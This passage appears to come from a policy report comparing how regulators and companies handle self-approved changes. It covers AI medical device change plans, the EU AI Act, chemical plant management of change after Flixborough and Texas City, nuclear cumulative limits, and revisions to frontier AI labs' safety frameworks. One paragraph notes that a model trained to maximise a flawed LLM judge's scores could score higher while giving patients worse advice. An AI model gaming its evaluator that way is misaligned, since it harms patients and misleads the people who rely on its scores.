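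Dabek's team called the low numbers a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices, and concluded that unidentified barriers were holding companies back. A good plan takes work to write, and the company has to know in advance what it will want to change. Some companies may also prefer to decide for themselves that an update doesn't need a new clearance. The final guidance is recent, and the jump in radiology in 2025 suggests that more companies are starting to use it.

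### Criticisms of the plans

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) noted that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper asked for protocols but gave no specific guidelines or examples, and that designing a protocol wasn't trivial. Some statistical methods guarantee only that a company will do nearly as well as it would have with the best available series of updates, which is of little use if all the updates are bad.

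The later guidance addresses much of this criticism with pages of questions for companies to consider and six worked examples. It still doesn't set general pass marks, which is defensible because an error rate that is acceptable for sorting X-rays could be dangerous in a ventilator. But without them, the quality of a plan depends heavily on the FDA reviewer who negotiates it.

Newer testing methods create a similar problem. Some developers use a large language model as a "judge" to score another model's answers, and the scores can determine which version they release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges. It proposes that, if a plan covers a change selected by a judge, the manufacturer should document an independent clinical evaluation of that change. This seems sensible, since a model trained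 to maximize a flawed judge's scores could score higher while giving patients worse advice. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how companies should evaluate an automated supervisor, but doesn't specify what evidence they need for a change that a judge selected.

The radiology study also found no public summary that described continuous monitoring of a device's performance after release or set a threshold at which declining performance would trigger retraining. The summaries scored an average of five on an eight-point scale of how completely they documented the plans, and at least one scored zero.

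The full plans may contain more than the summaries. The FDA's guidance asks companies to describe their monitoring and suggests that they consider how to return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. Companies can also withhold trade secrets from the public. But hospitals can't check undisclosed safeguards, and publishing the level of performance that triggers action would probably reveal little about how a model works. Making standardised reporting a condition of authorisation, as the study proposes, would therefore be worth the modest drawbacks.

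Others object that plans only cover changes a company can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. This limits how useful the plans are, but any advance review would have the same limit, because the FDA can't judge a change that the company can't yet describe. The company can still submit an unforeseen change in the usual way.

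A plan also can't make up for weak evidence behind the original device. Only three of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). A company may show that each update detects disease as accurately as the original even though no one knows whether the original helped patients.

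### Pre-determined changes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and included in the system's technical documentation are exempt.

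For medical devices, private organisations called notified bodies carry out many of these assessments, whereas the FDA reviews American plans itself. The Act also gives less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define its future changes. One notified body might accept "periodic retraining on new hospital data", while another might insist on the tests and pass marks the FDA expects.

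Device makers also face two EU laws with different tests for changes. The AI Act's concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the Medical Device Regulation, so permission for a change under one law may not be enough under the other. A proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation would add change plans, which could bring the two laws closer together.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date until as late as August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

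## Management of change in chemical plants

American chemical plants may need permits for their buildings or emissions, but no federal agency approves the safety of their process design the way the NRC approves a reactor. Instead, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects the public, require companies to review changes before making them, a process called management of change (MOC). The company writes the procedure, carries out the review and approves the change itself, so of the regimes covered so far, this one is closest to the position of AI developers.

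### Flixborough

The practice grew largely out of an explosion at a factory near the English village of Flixborough. The factory, owned by Nypro, made a raw material for nylon. Hot cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, flowed under pressure through six reactors in a row, each 14 inches lower than the last.

On 27 March 1974, staff at the Flixborough plant found the fifth reactor leaking from a crack about six feet long. At a meeting the next morning, managers decided to remove it, connect the fourth reactor to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart the plant. The official inquiry report, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), found that nobody at the meeting seemed to think this was more than a "routine plumbing job".

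The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The pipe also needed bends because the two reactors were at different heights. Staff calculated that the pipe could carry the flow, and that a straight pipe could withstand the pressure. They didn't calculate the forces on a bent pipe between two flexible joints, including a thrust of about 38 tonnes. They drew the design only in chalk on the workshop floor, and didn't consult the joint manufacturer's guide, which clearly warned against this arrangement without proper support. The pipe was ready by the evening of 29 March.

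It held for about two months. On Saturday 1 June it failed, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and would probably have killed many more on a weekday.

The works engineer had left early that year, and Nypro hadn't found a replacement. The most senior managers were chemical engineers, and nobody on site had both the mechanical training and the authority to challenge the design. Nypro had told staff they could call an outside engineer if they had a problem, but people who think a job is routine have little reason to call. The inquiry thought a qualified works engineer would have insisted on finding the cause of the crack and inspecting the other reactors before the plant restarted. That would have kept the plant shut for several days, and someone might have noticed the problem with the pipe in that time.

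The crack came from an earlier change. Staff had sprayed cooling water on small cyclohexane leaks to dilute them, and nitrates in the water had corroded the reactor's steel. The staff probably didn't think of this as a change to the plant.

Engineers have since argued about what set off the final failure. One theory is that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and caused a sudden rise in pressure. But according to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, such a surge would probably not have broken a well-built plant, so the bypass would still be at fault even if the theory is correct.

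The inquiry into the 1974 Flixborough explosion recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant. Mundy points out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that few people in the industry appreciated the idea of managing change at the time. The inquiry also found that Nypro stored more than 430,000 gallons of dangerous liquids but had licences for only 8,500. The excess storage didn't contribute to the explosion, but it shows that a licensing system can exist without controlling much.

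### What the rules require

OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992. It covers processes that involve more than a set quantity of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. Paragraph (l) requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. The company must consider five things before any such change:

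| What the company must consider | What this might have meant at Flixborough |
|---|---|
| The technical basis for the change | Can the bent pipe and its joints withstand the forces on them? |
| Its impact on safety and health | If the pipe breaks, who will be nearby? |
| Changes to operating procedures | Do operators need to keep the pressure lower? |
| How long the change will last | When will a permanent repair replace the pipe? |
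| Who must authorise it | Who can approve the design while there is no works engineer? |

The question about time matters because temporary changes often get less attention than permanent ones. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* warn that temporary changes have caused catastrophes and tend to become permanent without a time limit.

The company must inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including maintenance workers and contractors, before restarting that part of the process. It must also update its procedures and its process safety information, which includes drawings and records of the plant's chemicals, equipment and safe operating limits. This information serves the same purpose as a reactor's safety report, but no regulator has approved it.

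If a modification is big enough to change those records, the company must also carry out a pre-startup safety review before dangerous chemicals enter the equipment. In the review, the company confirms that workers built the modification as designed, the procedures are adequate, training is finished and the MOC requirements have been met.

EPA's version, 40 CFR 68.75, is almost identical. The wording reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) lists the same five considerations.

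Both rules list what a company must consider but leave the conclusion to the company. They have no equivalent of the eight criteria for reactors, and they don't require the company to ask OSHA or EPA before making a change, however risky. If a review concludes that a new catalyst makes an explosion slightly more likely, a manager can still authorise the change. Paragraph (l) also doesn't specify how long a company must keep its reviews.

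The company must analyse the hazards of each process as a whole and update that analysis at least every five years. This gives it a chance to catch a bad change it missed earlier, but the change could have been in place for years by then.

### Replacement in kind

The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". Without this exemption, a plant would need a review every time someone replaced a worn bolt with an identical one.

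The exemption is safe only if the specification covers every property that matters. Suppose a plant pumps a solvent, and the specification for the pump's seal gives its size, temperature rating and pressure rating. The original seal is made of a rubber that resists the solvent, but nobody wrote down the type of rubber because the supplier sold only one. Years later, the plant buys a cheaper seal with the same size and ratings, made of a different rubber. It meets the written specification, so a mechanic installs it without a review. The solvent slowly softens the seal, and the pump starts to leak.

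OSHA requires a plant's records to include the materials its equipment is made of, so an inspector could call the specification incomplete, but the mechanic has no way of knowing that.

The exemption can cover even more replacements if an engineer then adds the cheaper seal to the site's list of approved parts to save paperwork. Crews can fit it to every pump of that size, including pumps that handle other chemicals. Each replacement looks routine, and the only real decision was the edit to the list. A company that wants fewer reviews therefore has an incentive to write looser specifications. The obvious remedy is to treat any edit to a specification as a change that needs its own review.

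### BP Texas City

By 2005 the management-of-change rule was 13 years old, and BP's refinery in Texas City had a written policy for following it. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit pumped liquid into a tower for three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed and the liquid ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge worked only within the bottom nine feet. The written procedure told operators to fill it to about 6.5 feet. In 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including the fatal one, they filled it beyond the gauge's range and no longer knew how much was inside. They did this because the level swung sharply during start-ups and could damage a furnace if it fell too low, but nobody had assessed the danger of overfilling the tower.

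The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but doesn't regulate plants. Its report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that BP's policy required a management of change (MOC) review before anyone revised a start-up procedure. In practice, managers let operators add, remove and alter steps without a review, or write "N/A" beside a step and do something else. Engineers and supervisors told investigators they hadn't known about the deviations, although the plant's computers had recorded them.

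Management of change depends on someone proposing a change, but overfilling the tower at Texas City became normal over several years without anyone proposing it. As a safeguard against this, the law requires companies to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. Managers at Texas City signed that certification each year, even though the procedure no longer matched what operators did and did not reflect several changes to the equipment.

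The refinery did use MOC to decide where to put trailers for contractors, but the CSB found that contractors moved into one large trailer before staff had finished the follow-up work from its review. All 15 people who died were in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum from which the liquid escaped, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. Even a review that identifies the right precautions can fail to protect people if a change goes ahead before those precautions are in place.

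### Staffing cuts and reorganisations

The CSB also concluded that badly managed mergers, leadership changes and budget cuts had greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe at Texas City. The control room had too few people to handle the workload during the start-up. The procedure required a check that staffing was "adequate" but didn't define the word. A trainee ticked the step off, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had discussed it.

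OSHA's rule doesn't mention staffing, mergers or budgets. In 2007 the CSB asked OSHA to add them. OSHA replied that the rule already covered such changes when they affected a process, and sent its regional offices a memo instead.

According to the memo *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), an organisational change needs a management of change (MOC) review if it leads to a change in chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. Suppose a plant cuts a shift from four operators to three, and the emergency procedure needs one person at each of four valves. The company has to change the procedure, so the staffing cut needs a review. A large cut to the maintenance budget would also need one if it meant testing equipment less often, but replacing an accountant at head office wouldn't.

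This is a reasonable reading of the rule, but it leaves out some dangerous changes. The plant could replace its four most experienced operators with new ones without changing any written procedure. The memo lists changes in experience among those that might need a review, but a manager could argue that nothing named in the rule has changed. The same problem applies to Flixborough's missing works engineer, whose departure didn't alter any equipment.

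The CSB called OSHA's response unacceptable in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013). A memo is easier to withdraw than a regulation, and the board worried that a company could successfully challenge a citation by arguing that the rule hadn't given it fair warning. The board also cited a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical processing companies assessed organisational changes in their MOC programmes, so many evidently hadn't read the rule the way OSHA later did.

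### How often weak management of change causes accidents

IChemE, the British institution for chemical engineers, describes poor management of change (MOC) as an underlying cause of many accidents since Flixborough, including the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. AIChE (2012), its American counterpart, described a later failure of temporary piping that was strikingly similar to Flixborough. Again, nobody had carried out an MOC review, and the piping lacked proper support.

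These examples don't establish a rate. In *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, the environmental law group Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths since 2004 at plants covered by EPA's rule, based on companies' own reports. These totals don't show how many of the incidents followed a badly managed change.

Even a reliable percentage would be hard to interpret. Plants change all the time, so someone investigating an explosion can usually find a recent change that could have been reviewed better. To know how much MOC helps, researchers would also need to know how many equally poor reviews were not followed by an accident. The cases show convincingly that an unreviewed change can kill people, but not how many accidents the rules have prevented.

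### Enforcement

Companies don't send their MOC reviews to OSHA. At least every three years, they must audit their own compliance with the whole process safety rule, correct any problems and keep the two latest audit reports. The audit team must include someone who knows the process, but it doesn't have to include anyone from outside the company.

OSHA can inspect a plant and cite a company for making a change without a written procedure. Fairfax also told inspectors to consider a citation when a review had identified a hazard but the company hadn't dealt with it in good time. This guidance partly makes up for the lack of approval criteria, because a company that documents a danger and ignores it creates evidence against itself. The threat of citation could also discourage candid reviews.

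But inspectors seldom look at MOC files without a prompt, and at most plants an outsider is most likely to read one after an accident. OSHA inspected Texas City several times after earlier deaths there, but the CSB found that OSHA hadn't made planned process safety inspections of the refinery a priority. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reported that the board also criticised OSHA for concentrating on workplaces with high injury rates. A refinery can have few falls and cuts while its risk of an explosion grows. OSHA later started special inspection programmes for refineries and chemical plants, but it still has no equivalent of the NRC's limited routine inspections of changes that plants approve themselves.

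Britain requires more of its most hazardous sites. Their operators must send the authorities a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and explains how the site prevents them, and must review it before making a modification that could significantly affect those dangers. The authorities examine the report without waiting for an accident and can stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient, though this isn't quite a licensing system. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, includes Flixborough as a case study in its guidance for these sites.

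### The federal rules in 2026

OSHA's rule still doesn't mention organisational changes, and the latest amendment OSHA lists is from 2013. EPA's rule has changed direction with each administration. The agency added requirements in 2017, removed or modified some of them in 2019, and restored many in 2024. Each version led to lawsuits, most of which are pending but inactive, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

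In February 2026 EPA proposed cutting back its 2024 Risk Management Program rule in 14 areas, including the requirements to consider safer technology, and bringing it closer to OSHA's rule. The basic MOC requirement is already nearly the same in both rules, so the dispute is mostly about EPA's other requirements. The comment period had closed by August, when Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Earthjustice still described the changes as a proposal in late September.

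In its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), EPA says one of its aims is to remove burdens where no specific data show that the rule has reduced accidents or would do so. Asking for evidence before imposing costs is fair, but a useful requirement could easily fail this test because major accidents at any one plant are rare and companies don't have to report the dangerous changes they catch in time.

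## How the regimes compare, and how small changes add up

| Regime | What the regulator approved | Who classifies a change | What needs prior approval | Baseline | What the company reports | How accumulated changes are treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | The plant and its safety report | Operator | A change that meets any of eight criteria or alters the technical specifications | Safety report, including the operator's own earlier changes | Summary at least every 24 months | Dose allowance shrinks near the limit; no running total |
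| Nuclear quality, emergency and security plans | The plan | Operator | Any reduction in commitments or effectiveness | The plan or commitments the NRC accepted | Self-approved changes, after 30 days to about two years | No allowance for small reductions |
| Department of Energy facilities | The safety analysis | Contractor, using an approved procedure | A discernible increase in risk, or a new type of accident or malfunction | Current safety analysis | Yearly summary of evaluated changes | Yearly update of the analysis, which needs no approval |
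| Aircraft | The type design | Manufacturer proposes; the FAA decides what is significant | Any appreciable effect on airworthiness | Certified design, seen together with earlier changes | Design data before a major change | The FAA considers related changes together |
| High-risk medical devices | Evidence that the device is safe and effective | Maker, subject to FDA review | An effect on safety or effectiveness | Device as currently approved | Supplements, notices and periodic reports | No set limit on supplements |
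| Cleared medical devices | Equivalence to an older device | Maker | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in use | An older device, often cleared the same way | No regular list of self-approved changes | No set limit on the chain of comparisons |
| Devices with a change control plan | The device and the plan | Maker, following the plan | Anything outside the plan | Both the original and the previous version | Notice to users; summary with the next submission | Maker assesses the combined effect in advance |
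| Chemical plants | No federal approval of the process design | Company | Nothing | Company's own process records | Nothing routine | Hazard analysis of the whole process at least every five years |

In each system the company is the first to judge its own change. The systems differ most in how much worse a company may make things before someone outside has to agree. Without that agreement, a company may not make its nuclear plans any worse, but it may make a reactor slightly worse, and chemical plants have no fixed limit. The systems also differ in how much the regulator hears. The FDA gets 30 days' notice before a company changes how it manufactures a pacemaker, while OSHA usually hears nothing about changes to a chemical plant.

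All of the regimes are weak at handling small changes that add up. Most of their tests apply to one change at a time, so a company can pass every test and still end up with something the regulator might have refused if it had seen all the changes together.

### Ten per cent at a time

The 10% allowance for accident doses at reactors applies afresh to each change, because the NRC counts the operator's earlier changes as part of the safety report. After n changes that use the full allowance, 0.9ⁿ of the original gap between the dose and the limit is left. For a plant with a dose of 10 rem and a limit of 25, that gives:

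| Changes using the full allowance | Calculated dose | Share of the original gap used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 rem | 10% |
| 7 | 17.8 rem | 52% |
| 22 | 23.5 rem | 90% |

Seven changes use more than half the gap, because 0.9⁷, or about 48% of it, remains. If the operator had combined all seven into one project, the increase of 7.8 rem would have been about five times what it could approve itself. This is a worst case, since few plants would make seven changes that all worsen the same accident by the maximum, but the 10% test wouldn't prevent it.

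For some accidents, a second limit stops the series of changes sooner. The NRC's explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (1999) describes a fuel-handling accident with a calculated dose of 50 rem to the thyroid. The regulatory limit is 300 rem, but NRC reviewers use a guideline of 75 rem for this accident. The largest increase allowed for one change is ten per cent of the gap to the regulatory limit, or 25 rem, so a single change of that size would bring the dose up to the guideline.

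Other increases are never counted. The NRC accepted industry guidance that lets an operator disregard an increase in an accident's frequency if it is too small or uncertain to establish. That is sensible for one change, since nobody can act on a difference they can't detect. But if 100 changes each made an accident 0.5% more frequent, the accident would become about 65% more frequent.

### 160 changes under the 2026 proposal

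Under the limits in the ACRS letter, each change that an operator justified by risk calculations could add just under 5×10⁻⁷ to the plant's core damage frequency, as long as the total stayed below 10⁻⁴. A plant that starts at 2×10⁻⁵ could add another 8×10⁻⁵, or about 160 changes of the largest size, and the operator could approve every one itself. The plant's estimated core damage frequency would then be five times what it was at the start.

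NRC staff estimates imply about five evaluations a year at a site with one reactor. At that rate, the plant would take 32 years to reach the cap even if every evaluation used the whole allowance. For a plant like this one, the limit on each change matters much more than the cap.

A fixed step is stricter than a 10% rule until the plant gets close to the cap. Ten per cent of this plant's gap would be 8×10⁻⁶, or 16 times the proposed allowance. The fixed step is looser only when the plant is within 5×10⁻⁶ of the cap, and the NRC could address this by allowing whichever increase is smaller.

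### Ways to keep count

The simplest remedy is to measure every change against the last version the regulator approved. The operator in the first example could then go from 10 rem to 11.5 on its own authority, in one step or several, but would need approval to go further.

A fixed baseline also treats improvements more fairly than the NRC's method, which measures each change from the current dose. Suppose the operator installs better filters and the dose falls from 10 rem to 6. The gap to the limit is then 19 rem, so the operator can add only 1.9 rem without approval. A later change that raises the dose to 9 rem needs approval, even though the plant is still better than the one the NRC licensed. Some commenters raised this problem before the 1999 rule, but the NRC chose to measure from the current dose.

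The drawback of a fixed baseline is that an operator could accumulate improvements and then give them all up in a single change that the NRC never reviewed, going from 6 rem to 11.5. Comparing each change with both the approved version and the previous one, as the FDA recommends for change control plans, would detect this as well as gradual decline, but it would also produce more applications.

The FAA relies more on judgement. Under the eCFR text, it considers a change "in context with all previous relevant design changes" when it decides whether the change is significant enough to need newer standards. In 2012 the agency reworded the rule so that manufacturers had to show compliance for "the change and areas affected by the change" instead of the "changed product". Canada's aviation regulator worried that people would judge several changes one by one and ignore their total effect on the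 aircraft. The FAA replied in 2013 that the new wording only limited what a manufacturer had to prove, and that it would still judge significance for the whole product. The Canadian worry was reasonable, since the international review of the 737 MAX later found the rules weak on cumulative effects.

Regulators can also track total risk. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies to licence amendments that rely on risk calculations. It calls for operators to consider a change in light of earlier ones, and it covers the plant's total risk as well as the increase from the change. In 1999 the NRC declined to use the guide's figures for self-approved changes, partly because its staff review every change made under the guide. The 2026 proposal would allow increases half as large as those the guide classes as very small.

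A running total is only as accurate as the model that produces it. Suppose a plant's estimated core damage frequency is 9×10⁻⁵, which leaves room for 20 full-sized changes. If analysts then update the model and the estimate falls to 4×10⁻⁵, there is room for 120, even though the plant itself hasn't changed. The new estimate may well be more accurate, but someone should check it before the operator relies on it to make more changes.

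Someone also has to track the combined effect of small changes. *Eliminate Formal Margin Management Programs*, from the trade association NEI, advised plants to drop their formal programmes for managing safety margins and rely on other tools, arguing that plants already understood their margins and considered them in decisions. The programmes may have duplicated other work, but without them it's less clear whose job it is to notice that ten departments have each used a little of the same margin.

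Caps and running totals also work only for things that can be measured. Doses and frequencies can be measured for a reactor, but there is no unit for how much weaker an emergency plan has become. For documents like that, the practical choices are to compare the text with the approved version or to review the whole document periodically.

A 2014 European Union directive requires operators to reassess the safety of each nuclear installation at least every ten years, under the regulator's supervision. Operators must check that the plant still matches its design basis and look for improvements, considering ageing, operating experience and newer standards. The United States has no equivalent requirement for its reactors.

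A full review can find combinations of changes that nobody evaluated together and, unlike the other remedies, can reassess the original approval. But it is expensive, and up to ten years of changes can build up between reviews. It works best as a backstop for a test that already limits each change.

### Fifty supplements to one approval

A product can move far from its original approval even when the regulator gets an application or notice for every change, as heart devices show. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted approvals of pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and related devices from 1979 to 2012. The FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements. The median original application had 50 supplements, and its approval remained active through successive supplements for a median of 15 years.

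Many of these were changes to manufacturing, but 37% altered the device's design. Rome and colleagues also looked at 64 supplements, filed from 2010 to 2012, of a type that often involves significant design changes. Only 15 (23%) included new clinical data. The researchers found that small changes in successive supplements could add up to a device that looked very different from the original, according to Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*.

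Two recalled defibrillator leads, Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St. Jude Medical's Riata, reached patients this way. Leads are the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart. The FDA approved both as supplements to devices from the mid-1990s, and each of those devices had at least 80 supplements by 2012. Doctors had implanted the leads in hundreds of thousands of patients before the recalls in 2007 and 2011, and researchers have linked them to multiple deaths.

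Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) tested whether supplements are linked to recalls in general, which two bad cases can't show. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers 373 devices approved from 2008 to 2019 and their 10,776 supplements. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind.

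The link may not be causal, as Dubin and colleagues acknowledge. A heavily used device gives its company more reasons to modify it and more chances to discover a fault. A company might also submit supplements because it is already trying to fix a problem. Half of the recalled devices had their first recall within 1.9 years of approval, when a typical device would have had only about five supplements. Many of those faults were probably in the original design or came from a single change, so accumulation can't explain all of the recalls.

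### Chains of cleared devices

For cleared devices the baseline moves, because a device's predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older one. Researchers call this "predicate creep". *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test, cleared in 2008, that identifies where a cancer started. The company compared it with software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and that software's maker had compared it with a test for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to match samples against a database.

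*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors, and 97% of the devices in the network descended from six meshes on sale before 1976, when Congress began requiring evidence that devices were safe and effective. The devices companies chose for comparison were only about 4.5 years old on average. Each comparison may have been fair, but the evidence at the start of the chain was thin or missing.

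Chains also branch, so a device can change faster than one small step at a time. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced a da Vinci surgical robot through a network of 50 devices in 15 product categories, including freezing instruments and ultrasonic cutters. They also describe a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined three features from different earlier devices. Each feature had a precedent, but the combination reached the market without clinical testing, and the maker had to recall the implant because it shed particles. The implant's ancestry included 95 devices, according to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013).

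A flaw can pass down a chain too. Zargar and Carr found that 12 of the 74 recent meshes with known ancestors (16%) descended from any of three meshes that companies had recalled for design or material flaws. That doesn't prove the newer meshes shared the flaws. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) provides stronger evidence. It found that devices whose predicates had a recall of the most serious kind were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves.

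An expert quoted by RAPS (2023), a professional society for regulatory specialists, objected that a recall may follow from a later change to a product that was safe when it served as a predicate. That may be true in any single case, but it doesn't easily explain a sixfold difference. Another possible explanation is that some kinds of device are riskier in ways the matching didn't capture.

### Why organisations drift

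The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation in a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured an organisation working inside a space with three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it goes out of business; if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can manage; and if it crosses the third, it has an accident. Managers push away from the financial boundary by cutting costs, and staff push away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the accident boundary, and nobody can see exactly where that is.

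At the nursery from the first section, the manager might save money by having one fewer adult on duty at lunchtime. The staff might prop open a fire door because it is hard to open while carrying a child. There is no fire, so nothing bad happens and both habits stay. Rasmussen thought that having several layers of protection could make this worse, because people can weaken one layer without any visible effect. Each person may also assume that the other layers are intact.

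In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how people came to accept warning signs before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to stay undamaged. When engineers found that hot gas had eroded one on an early flight, they analysed the damage and concluded that there was enough margin to keep flying. Later flights came back with more damage, and the engineers judged it partly by what they had already accepted, so their baseline moved. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, it happened even though people mostly followed NASA's procedures and documented their reasoning.

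The main objection to both theories is that drift is easy to see only after an accident. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the steps that led to it and ignore the ones that didn't. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who are told how an event turned out rate that outcome as more likely than people who aren't told. Organisations also adapt constantly, and many of their shortcuts are harmless or even safer than the official procedure. If every accident counts as evidence of drift, and nobody looks for drift where there was no accident, neither theory can be proved wrong.

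This is a good reason to distrust drift as an explanation of any particular disaster. It is a weaker objection to measuring change from a fixed baseline, which doesn't require knowing where the accident boundary is. At Texas City, BP could have compared its start-up records with the written procedure without knowing how close the refinery was to an explosion. To find out whether distance from the baseline predicts accidents, researchers would have to measure it at places that haven't had an accident. Dubin and colleagues came closer to this than an accident investigation can, because 276 of the devices they followed had no recall.

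## How AI developers revise their safety frameworks now

Anthropic put nine versions of its safety framework into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Neither company needed outside approval for any of them. The frameworks' rules for their own revision mostly cover who approves changes inside the company and what the company publishes.

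### Who can change a framework

The most specific revision clause is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors). The clause does not let the trust veto changes.

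OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and Europe. Under the newer framework's section on change management, several executives and an internal safety group can propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. "Material" updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The section doesn't specify whether either body can reject an update.

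That section covers only the newer framework, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the older one the foundation of its approach and uses it for important decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks under the Preparedness Framework.

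Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is the vaguest of the three. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review any new version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Frontier Governance Framework) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Executives or the Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
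| Who decides | Board | Legal department oversees; boards see material updates | Unnamed governance bodies review |
| When the public sees it | On or before the day it takes effect | Changes and reasons within 30 days after a material update | No deadline |
| What explains it | Changelog | Changelog with justifications for material updates | List of changes |

None of these clauses sets a standard that the change itself must meet. Anthropic's board would follow the same procedure to weaken a safeguard as to strengthen one.

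Anthropic comes closest to a test in two related documents. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of planned safety work, and the company promises to "strive to avoid" making the goals less ambitious just because it can't meet them. Its Risk Reports assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in a Risk Report and make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. This requirement loosely resembles the reactor criteria, but it applies to safeguards and not to revisions of the policy.

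A company can also change how its framework works without revising the text. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", test results indicating that a model may soon reach a dangerous level of capability. When a model hits one, the company investigates. If it decides that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. The original threshold may well have been too low, but the people who move it are also the people who would otherwise have to act on the alert. The framework doesn't require them to publish the old and new thresholds.

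### What readers can compare

Anthropic keeps the fullest public record of its revisions. Its changelog gives reasons for most versions, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. The list of versions also links to "redlines", copies that mark every change in the text, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.

Version 3.0, the biggest revision, has no listed redline. The changelog describes it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate post for the reasons. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but a table showing what happened to each old commitment would have been possible. Without one, readers have to trace the commitments through two long documents themselves.

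The changelog also compares each version only with the one before. Someone who wants to know how the July 2026 policy differs from the 2023 original has to combine eight sets of changes, and the previous section showed how much can get lost that way.

Anthropic handles its Roadmap better. It archives the original wording of goals that it completes or meaningfully modifies, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One goal was to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported completing this in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. Readers can use the archived wording to check whether the company met that goal or an easier one.

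### Five revisions

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
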